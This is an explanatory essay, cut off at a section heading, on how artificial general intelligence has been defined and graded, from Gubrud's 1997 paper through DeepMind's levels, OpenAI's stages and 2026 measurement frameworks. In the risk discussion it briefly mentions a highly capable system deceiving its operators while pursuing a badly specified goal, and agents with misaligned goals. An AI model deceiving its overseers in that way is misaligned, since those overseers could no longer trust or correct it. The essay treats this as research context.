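# Defining artificial general intelligence: levels, thresholds and claims of progress

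## Where the term came from and what a definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-like ability. The word "general" distinguishes it from "narrow" AI, which handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease, and cannot carry its skill over to another. Several large AI companies have made AGI their stated goal. Researchers disagree about whether it is decades away, close, or already here. Much of that disagreement arises because people who use the term differ on which tasks count, which people the machine has to match, and how well and how widely it has to match them.

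### How the phrase arose

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies might set off an arms race. It came from outside AI research, and AI researchers did not notice it. Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as software that at least equals the human brain "in complexity and speed", picks up general knowledge and reasons with it, and could take a person's place in almost any phase of industrial or military operations. The systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud worried that a war economy without people in it would lose a restraint on war, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars.

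The phrase entered AI research separately. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would be controversial. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, published as *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he conceded that narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it anyway. Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* also gives that year,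 but Goertzel's own account gives 2005. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title.

An obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for nearly the same idea. Goertzel objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting label for a program like IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion. He also objected that "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it in 1980 for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. "AGI" carried no such thesis, and it echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from the fact that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others.

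The new term marked a contrast with narrow AI, which *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) illustrates with IBM's Watson. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, yet got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any frequent flier could have answered. To adapt its technology to insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score new data by hand. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person each time she meets a new kind of task. On this view, a system can be excellent at what it does and still be narrow if it takes a lot of outside work to get it to do something else.

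One of Goertzel's reservations about his own term was that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will solve some kinds of problems better than others. He had separately proposed a formal way to distinguish how general an intelligence is from how much of it there is, and researchers at Google DeepMind later built their levels of AGI on a similar distinction. If generality comes in degrees, anyone who wants to say whether a given system is AGI has to draw a line somewhere, and the early definitions drew it in quite different places.

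### Three early standards

*Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline of such statements, reproduces Goertzel's own definition, which begins "loosely speaking". Under this definition, an AGI has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". The definition combines inner features (self-understanding, self-control) with abilities, especially learning. It does not mention people or specify whether the problems must be ones that a child, a plumber or a physicist could solve.

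Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He made the proposal in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005, quoted at length in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*) and suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) again draw examples from a public list of more than 1,500 jobs, including financial examiner, roofer's helper, dishwasher, paralegal and marriage counsellor. He asked "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" of colleagues who might call the test far too difficult.

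Nilsson amended the test in the same article. Many present jobs will disappear for reasons other than automation, as buggy-whip making did, so he required only that machines be able to do a job, whether or not any employer uses them for it. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), which records the change, leans towards this test as the best working definition then available. However, the test doesn't require any one machine to be general. A firm could in principle raise the fraction of automated jobs to 100 per cent with 1,500 separate machines, each as narrow as Deep Blue. Nilsson saw this problem and argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the jobs, but this was advice on how to reach the goal and did not change how the fraction is calculated.

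The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter applies the term to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI still had this wording in the charter in June 2026, but it has also described AGI in other ways. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, another page on the company's website, described it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which replaces work with a quality that nobody has said how to measure. In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered a looser definition, also recorded in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, of a system that tackles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This version requires AI to match humans rather than outperform them,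 and in "many fields" rather than in "most economically valuable work". *Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, keeps the company's mission but does not define AGI.

Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's charter classify some systems differently, although the essay *agi (disambiguation)* is right that both belong to a long drift towards the practical and measurable. A system that does every job on Nilsson's list acceptably, but none better than the people now employed, gets full marks on the employment test and is not AGI under the charter. A system that beats people at six tenths of all paid work and is useless at the rest is AGI under the charter, but it scores 0.6 on the employment test, which doesn't settle whether it is AGI. Goertzel's definition would exclude either system if it learned everything in training and could pick up nothing new afterwards.

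### A precise measure that nobody can compute

One might hope to end this sort of quarrel with mathematics, and Legg, who had supplied the name, tried. In 2007 he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter summed up intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the sentence into a formula for what they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

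- π is the agent, understood as a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It measures success at one "goal".
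- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment by the length of its shortest program. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, a 20-bit program gives about a millionth, and each additional bit halves the weight. Simple environments therefore count most, in keeping with the rule that one should prefer the simpler hypothesis. The formula captures the contrast between narrow and general. A chess program collects reward in environments that resemble chess and almost nowhere else, so its total stays tiny however well it plays. The formula leaves out everything about how an agent works inside, including self-understanding.

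Every symbol in the formula has an exact meaning, but nobody can compute the result. To know K(μ), one would have to prove that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some shorter candidates may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. A researcher can lower the estimate by finding shorter programs, but in general cannot prove that the search is complete. E is also infinite. A researcher could sample some short programs, stop each one after a time limit and average the results, but the answer would then depend partly on the sampling method and the time limit. It would also depend on the programming language used to measure length, since an environment that is short to describe in one language may be long in another. Hutter had already described an ideal agent for this kind of problem, called AIXI, in 2000, and a description quoted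 in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* calls that agent "not computable" as well.

Even if someone could compute Υ, it would rank agents without showing which ones are AGI, because Legg and Hutter set no value at which general intelligence begins. Nobody knows what a human adult, the natural choice for a threshold, would score. That score might be low, because the weights depend only on program length, and many of the environments with the most weight bear no relation to anything people do. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, objected to the whole aim in 2019. In a passage quoted in *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, he calls it "conceptually unsound" to pursue general intelligence in an absolute sense, since a system is only ever general over some scope of tasks.

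In the "coffee test", one of four candidate definitions that MIRI lists, a robot must enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine, the coffee and the right buttons. Although Υ is precise, the coffee test is much closer to an operational definition, one that states the measurement by which people decide whether a system meets it. The test involves no mathematics, and anyone could run it.

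A test can be easy to judge and still not measure general intelligence, as the history of chess shows. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Chess has clear rules and an undisputed winner, but the machines that mastered it could only play chess. MIRI draws the same lesson from Google's driverless car, which could handle open roads partly because engineers had mapped nearly every street beforehand.

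### Five choices

A definition that people can apply, and whose result means what they take it to mean, has to settle five matters: the tasks, the people used for comparison, the level of performance, the share of tasks on which the system must reach that level, and the conditions of the trial. Put together, they give a general form:

A system is AGI if, under stated conditions, it scores at or above the p-th percentile of population H on at least a share c of the tasks in set T.

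Here p = 50 means "as well as the median member of H", and c = 0.9 means "on nine tasks in ten". The form does not suit every definition equally well (it has no term for Goertzel's self-understanding, for example), but it shows what a writer has left out.

The set of tasks, T, has narrowed over time. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes a shift from everything a person can do, including car repair, to what a person can do at a computer, and then to the economically valuable part of that. The article dates the term to the mid-20th century, some decades too early, so its chronology needs care. But the narrowing is easy to see when comparing Gubrud's mines and airplanes, or Nilsson's dishwashers, with a definition that counts only work at a computer. Narrowing T brings AGI closer even if the machines don't improve.

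A percentile means little without a stated reference population, H. Because lawyers make up far less than a tenth of all adults, a system can draft a contract better than 90% of adults and still do it worse than nearly every lawyer. Its percentile is 90 if H is all adults, but close to zero if H is people who draft contracts for a living. A definition must also specify the percentile p that the system has to reach within H, because "human-level" could describe the median or the world's best about equally well.

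Letting H change from task to task creates another problem. MIRI doubts that any single human could pass the vocational exams for a long list of jobs. A machine that matched the median practitioner in each of 1,500 occupations would be ordinary at each job, but no person has ever had that range of skills. MIRI replies that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all the exams given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train itself much faster. This may well be fair, but it compares the machine with what people could learn to do rather than with what they can do now.

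Most definitions express coverage, c, with the word "most", but how much a system covers depends on the unit being counted. Imagine an economy of 100 workers: 20 programmers, 10 paralegals, 5 proofreaders, 40 dishwashers and 25 roofers' helpers, in which the office workers earn three times as much as the others. A system that outperforms people in the three office jobs and can do nothing else covers 60 per cent of occupations, about 62 per cent of wages and 35 per cent of workers. The more jagged a system's capabilities are, meaning far better than people's on some tasks and far worse on others, the more the choice of unit matters. An average score over all the tasks would hide that unevenness, while a share of tasks passed at least counts the failures.

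Writers most often leave the conditions unstated. Adams and colleagues warned that without a full specification of the agent, its tasks and its environment, a team can give a convincing demonstration that other researchers will struggle to repeat or compare. Their own requirements include a condition on training, that new tasks should not need reprogramming. Another condition is autonomy. Interconnects asks whether passing the employment test means no human involvement at all, and expects people to want a human in the loop even once AGI exists. Cost is also a condition. When OpenAI's o3 model made its large gain on Chollet's puzzles, it cost about $30 per task in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News. Neither Nilsson nor OpenAI stated a condition on cost, so their definitions don't settle whether a machine that solves a puzzle for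 $3,000 has matched a person who solves it easily.

Filled in for their two definitions, the form looks like this:

| Choice | Employment test (2005) | Charter (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, T | Paid jobs, with a public list of more than 1,500 as the example. Blank: how to examine a system in each job | "Economically valuable work". Blank: any list, and whether physical work counts |
| Population, H | By implication, the people who ordinarily do the job | "Humans". Blank: which ones |
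| Level, p | "Acceptably". Blank: any percentile, and who judges | "Outperform". Blank: whether this means the average worker or the best |
| Coverage, c | A fraction to track over time. Blank: a pass mark, beyond "most" in one passage | "Most". Blank: whether to count jobs, workers, hours or wages |
| Conditions | The capability to automate is enough. Blank: cost, tools, supervision | "Highly autonomous". Blank: how autonomous, with what tools and training, at what cost |

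The charter has an entry in every row but gives no numbers. Other people have supplied some of the values, usually because they had to ask somebody a question. In a 2014 survey of experts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as "a typical human", which roughly fixes H and p but leaves c at "most". Katja Grace and colleagues, in a survey first run in 2016, asked about unaided machines that accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", which sets c at 1 and adds a condition on cost. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI* lists both definitions, though they describe different machines.

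Nilsson's test is the easier of the two definitions to complete. MIRI suggests drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence, and counting how many a system passes. The pass mark would replace both H and p. This would be an operational definition, but it would use exams in place of Nilsson's jobs. David Rein, a computer scientist at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told Science News that passing the bar exam or medical boards gives few guarantees of expert performance in messy real conditions. A system could therefore pass such exams even though no law firm or hospital could use it.

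## Grading systems by level of performance and breadth

A definition of AGI with a single threshold sorts every system into AGI or not AGI, so people who disagree about the threshold disagree about which systems qualify. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known alternative, a graded scale, in *Levels of AGI* (2023). Their grid grades systems by performance, or how well they do a task compared with people, and by generality, or how wide a range of tasks they can do that well. They published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and last revised it in September 2025.

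### The case for a scale

A yes-or-no definition of AGI can put systems with very different abilities in the same class. For example, two office systems might both fail a strict definition, even though one does most tasks about as well as a new recruit and the other does nearly all of them better than an experienced professional. An employer or a regulator would treat the two very differently. If the first system developed into the second over five years, this progress would not change its classification.

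Different risks also arise at different levels of performance. Morris and colleagues expect economic disruption and job losses once general systems reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults. They associate most concerns about human extinction with higher levels, where a system might deceive its operators while pursuing a badly specified goal. Some risks shrink as systems become more capable, because the systems make fewer simple mistakes. A government that waited for a single AGI threshold would prepare for these risks too early or too late.

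A scale can also help people who define AGI differently agree on how capable a system is. Morris and colleagues write that if you asked 100 AI experts to define AGI, you would probably get 100 related but different definitions. Someone who thinks the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI and someone who reserves the term for machines better than nearly every worker could still give ChatGPT the same grade, but only if there is a way to measure its abilities.

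### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues built the grid after reviewing nine earlier definitions. They rejected two because those definitions concern what happens inside the machine. Searle's "strong AI" requires a mind, and scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a computer. Gubrud's 1997 definition requires the complexity and speed of a brain, but transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, have succeeded without learning as people do. The Turing test does measure behaviour, but in practice it mostly shows how easy people are to fool, and language models already pass some versions of it.

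Other definitions named the right sort of ability but left too much unspecified. Legg and Goertzel described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, but did not say which tasks or which people. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's, and proposed five tests, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Failing some of them might show that a system is not AGI, but passing all five would not prove that it is. The cooking test also requires a robot. "Levels of AGI" raised no objection to the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition, a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, and kept its emphasis on learning.

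Two of the nine rely on money. OpenAI's charter suggests economic value as a possible measure, but this may miss abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence. The measure also seems to require that someone deploy the system, which law or public opinion might prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues liked the complexity of this task but thought it too narrow, and they worried about what a system might do if profit were its only target.

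Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. The reply to them is that a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is general but not good enough. This is why the grid has separate dimensions for performance and breadth.

From this review came six principles:

1. Judge capabilities and ignore processes. A system need not think like a person or be conscious.
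2. Measure generality and performance separately, and require both.
3. Test cognitive and metacognitive tasks. Metacognitive ones include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability adds to generality but is not a requirement.
4. Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Use tasks that resemble real ones people value ("ecological validity"), even where these are harder to score.
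6. Describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The fourth and fifth principles can conflict. "Levels of AGI" graded the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" on what it could produce, but added that in practice it might only be "Competent", because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. The paper calls for tests that approximate performance in ordinary use, which makes the grade depend partly on the users.

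### The grid

In the grid, "narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | People doing small tasks through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
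| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

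The examples date from 2023. The 2025 revision renamed Level 4 "Exceptional" and still lists no general system at Level 3 or above. Language models appear twice because a system can be Emerging overall and Competent at short essays or simple coding.

Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI, at Level 2, best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's and Shanahan's, and that reaching it may set off rapid social change. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Level 1, though calling that level "Emerging AGI" may widen the term. They consider OpenAI's charter closer to Level 4, which is a demanding interpretation because the charter gives no percentile. A system that outperformed the median worker at most jobs would arguably satisfy the charter's wording at Level 2.

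The grid settles two choices that the charter leaves open, giving a percentile for every level above Emerging and naming a reference population. It does not list the tasks. "Levels of AGI" argues that nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, so it calls for a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, but does not provide one. It also does not settle whether the people in the comparison may use tools, though for self-driving cars it tentatively favours allowing them, since the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern safety aids.

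"Levels of AGI" also leaves open what share of tasks a system must perform at a given level to count as general at that level. It suggests that the share should be very high but probably below 100 per cent, because people are uneven as well, and it deliberately does not set a figure such as 90 per cent. Yet it also says that a system which passes "the majority" of the benchmark at some level can, for practical purposes, count as general at that level, and a majority could be 51 per cent. Without a fixed threshold, two careful testers with identical results could award different grades.

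Generality has only two columns, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that it comes in degrees. Above a null value, their own scale has five steps:

- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks
- G.3: several different domains
- G.4: most domains of human cognition
- G.5: all of them

They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. On the grid, the first two would both be simply narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, repeats the criticism and reproduces the finer scale. The extra steps are an improvement, but the scale still needs a performance standard, because it requires an agent to show "mastery" at G.2 and to operate "successfully" at G.4 without setting a percentile for either.

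### Autonomy and the comparison with driving

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of AGI. Morris and colleagues put it on a scale of its own, which starts at Level 0, where a person does everything, and has five further levels:

- Level 1, tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts of it, as with a grammar checker.
- Level 2, consultant: the AI does something substantial when a person calls on it, such as summarizing a set of documents.
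- Level 3, collaborator: person and AI work as equals and coordinate their goals.
- Level 4, expert: the AI leads, while a person gives guidance or does sub-tasks.
- Level 5, agent: the AI works with full autonomy.

"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability because a capable system makes a way of working possible without obliging anyone to choose it. A school may want pupils to write without help however good the software becomes, and a company with a very capable system may still keep a person in charge. The paper still links the two scales, describing the consultant role as likely with Emerging AGI and the agent role as likely only with a general system at the 99th percentile or above. Each role has its own risks. People who rely on a tool may lose skills, while handing work over to an agent raises the risks of misaligned goals and concentrated power. Separate scales also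 make it possible to describe a dangerous case in which someone gives a mediocre system more freedom than its abilities justify.

Morris and colleagues modelled their whole scheme on the driving levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which run from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. They hoped that levels of AGI would likewise give policymakers and engineers a common language. But SAE's levels describe how the driving is divided between person and machine, and under what conditions. They don't measure how well the machine drives compared with people, so their nearest counterpart is the autonomy scale, not the grid. Morris and colleagues' own classification supports this, since they say a Level 5 self-driving car would probably be a Level 4 or 5 *narrow* AI, not AGI.

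Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy and generality separately. They rate a Waymo car above Claude 3.5 Sonnet for autonomy (A.4 against A.3) but below it for generality (G.2 against G.3). Driving is also a single task, and engineers can describe its roads, weather and speeds, but nobody has a comparable description of "a wide range of non-physical tasks". People discuss partial automation in driving without first settling whether the "self-driving car" has arrived, and that habit carries over to AGI. A shared vocabulary is useful, but the driving levels also have a standards body that maintains their definitions.

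### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew up a different kind of scale. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the short descriptions from a company document, and PYMNTS adds some detail:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving, which the report explained as that of a person with a doctorate.
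3. Agents: systems that can take actions, for several days on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second. It called the levels a work in progress in a post of 23 July, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024).

The Bloomberg report, as carried by The Edge Singapore, also describes DeepMind's grid and the driving levels, but OpenAI's stages differ from both because they rank kinds of use. Only the second stage has anything like a reference population, and none has a percentile or a required share of tasks. A program that books a table correctly one time in three could therefore fit the description "can take actions".

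It is also doubtful that systems must reach the stages in order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of proteins, already helps scientists make discoveries, and helping with invention is the fourth stage, but it cannot hold a conversation, which is the first. The order can be defended as a forecast of what a single line of general-purpose models will learn to do next, but that forecast could be wrong, whereas the order of a percentile scale does not depend on a forecast.

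Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale, since building it is the company's mission. The charter's wording doesn't settle this, because a system might outperform people at most paid work while acting as an agent for individual users, at the third stage, long before it could run a company. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the upper stages describe superintelligence, although OpenAI presented them as levels of human-level AI. That seems right about the fifth stage at least, since no single person can do the work of a large organization.

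### Who are the skilled adults?

A percentile requires a group of people and a way to rank them, so DeepMind's grid is less exact than its percentiles make it look beside OpenAI's stages. Morris and colleagues define the group as adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of literate adults. For most tasks, nobody has defined exactly who belongs to that group, let alone tested them.

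A system's grade can depend on who counts as a "skilled adult", which could reasonably mean anyone who can program or only professional programmers. Suppose 1,000 adults can write some code, and 100 of them do it for a living. A system that beats all 900 amateurs and 20 of the professionals is at the 92nd percentile of people who can program, which makes it Expert, but at the 20th percentile of professional programmers, which is below Competent.

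"Levels of AGI" itself shifts between comparison groups. It grades DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system makes better images than most people can draw, but the standard for that grade is the 90th percentile of people who can draw well, which most people can't. At the top of the grid, there may be no humans to compare with. The paper suggests that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals, and human percentiles can't measure skills that no human has.

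They concede that their placements are approximate and that unambiguous placements need a standard set of tests. This is a fair answer for tasks that can be set as an exam, because testers can recruit a sample of people and publish their scores. It helps less with work such as managing a team or raising a child, because the people who do it disagree about what a good result is.

### Ten abilities and a fixed comparison group

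In March 2026, a DeepMind group that again included Morris and Legg addressed the measurement problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

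Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten cognitive faculties. An independent party checks the tasks, which the testers keep private so that the answers cannot leak into the system's training data. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a "cognitive profile".

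This specifies some of what the grid left open. It replaces an unlimited list of tasks with ten headings and many named sub-abilities. It also uses the same reference population throughout, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma in the United States). Testers no longer have to decide who counts as a skilled writer or programmer.

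The new population also changes what a percentile means. Few people in such a sample are doctors, so a system at the sample's 99th percentile for medical knowledge might not even be Competent on the 2023 grid, which compares it with people who have medical skills. A 99th percentile score against the new sample is therefore not equivalent to Level 4 on the grid. Burnell and colleagues say that a score at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

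The ten-faculty framework doesn't turn a system's profile into a level. It suggests that a system below the median on one or more faculties will probably struggle with some real tasks, and that one above the median on all ten will probably do well in many settings. The framework treats this link between faculties and useful work as a hypothesis that still needs empirical study.

Tools also complicate the measurement. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. The result then depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. If a test of memory for historical events allows a web search, it measures search ability. Burnell and colleagues leave such cases to the designer of each test, but ask that the people in the sample at least get the same tools.

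Most of the tests have not been built yet. The largest gaps are in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. The 2023 paper treats the first two as prerequisites for generality, so the grid's most important requirement is also among the hardest to check. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest on Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, to produce the missing evaluations. The three profiles plotted in the framework paper are of hypothetical systems.

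### A level for a jagged system

Even when the tasks and the people used for comparison are fixed, a system may not have a single level, because current AI is jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and weak at others. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) attribute this to training data that record what people do but not the mental processes behind it. *A Definition of AGI*, which scores systems against a well-educated adult, reports totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with uneven scores across abilities.

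A system's level depends on how many tasks it must perform at that level. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on five, the 60th on four and the 20th on one. The system is a Virtuoso if AGI at a given level requires that level on half the tasks, Competent if it requires nine in ten, and Emerging at best if it requires all ten. Its average percentile is about 76, which doesn't match its result on any task.

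In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) define a system's general level as the minimum standard it reaches in all areas, and call its better skills spikes. (This Altman is Dan Altman of DeepMind.) The system in the example is therefore Emerging, with spikes. They would report the spikes separately, in a profile that expresses each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. They cap extreme values, for instance at 3, so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the profile. The standard deviation of the z-scores is the "jaggedness index", which is zero if the system is equally good, or equally bad, at everything.

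They illustrate the method with two Gemini models and two tests, AIME 2025 (a difficult mathematics contest for school students) and ARC-AGI-1 (Chollet's first set of visual puzzles).

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: score (z) | Gemini 3 Pro: score (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 (1.99) | 14.25 (2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (0.47) |
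| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3 per cent at mathematics and the bottom 16 per cent at the puzzles. Its successor was just under the 99th percentile at mathematics and at about the 68th at the puzzles. If these two tests were the whole benchmark, the floor would have risen from below Competent to Competent in one generation, with almost all of the improvement coming from the puzzles, the weaker skill.

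This is the closest that DeepMind's 2026 papers come to placing a recent model on the grid, but it does not amount to a placement. Two tests cannot establish generality, and the authors treat the mathematics sample as experts but not the puzzle sample. They present the figures only to illustrate the method. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list "ChatGPT4.5" at the Emerging level in a footnote that summarizes the grid, but they report no tests for it. Anyone who now claims that a model is "Competent AGI" has to supply both the benchmark and the result.

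Grading a system by its weakest skills makes a single grade possible, but it can understate what the system will do. Coey, in *On Jaggedness*, argues that worst-case measures mislead when a system's skills are very uneven. By the time such a system's weakest skill reaches the human median, its other skills may be far beyond anyone's. Whether the worst case matters depends on the use, since one correct proof settles a mathematical problem however many attempts failed, but a single disastrous conversation can do lasting harm. Morris and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think a system that is exceptionally strong in some areas could transform parts of the economy long before its weakest skills reached the level of AGI, so they propose reporting a profile of its skills alongside its level.

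Performance can also be uneven within a single task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly but confidently give a wrong answer to another that looks much the same. Users may not be able to tell in advance which prompts a model will answer correctly. A percentile for "contract drafting" averages over these failures, so a lawyer could have much more reason to rely on one system than on another with the same percentile. Finer categories would help only if testers knew where the failures were. Otherwise, a grade would need a measure of reliability as well as a percentile, such as how often a system fails on small variations of a task it has already done correctly.

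## Holding AGI to one fixed human standard

Some researchers set a single demanding bar for AGI and measure how far each system falls short, which avoids having to pick a level for a system with uneven abilities. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and more than thirty co-authors set the bar at the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. François Chollet sets it at how efficiently people learn things that nothing has prepared them for. They disagree about what to measure, and the abilities that Chollet's puzzles test account for only five of the hundred points in Hendrycks's scheme.

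### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". These correspond to breadth and depth, the two dimensions of DeepMind's grid, but this definition fixes a required value for each. Its authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who works on the theory of human abilities that the paper draws on.

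The definition covers only mental abilities, so it leaves out motor skills and touch. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "Replacement AI" if it does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. A system could therefore be AGI in their sense without replacing the dishwashers on Nilsson's list of jobs.

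To turn the definition into a score, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. The theory draws on more than a century of studies in which researchers gave people many different mental tests and looked for scores that rise and fall together. It arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits, at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow it.

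The framework adapts the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. It defines AGI as a system that scores 100%.

### How a domain earns its points

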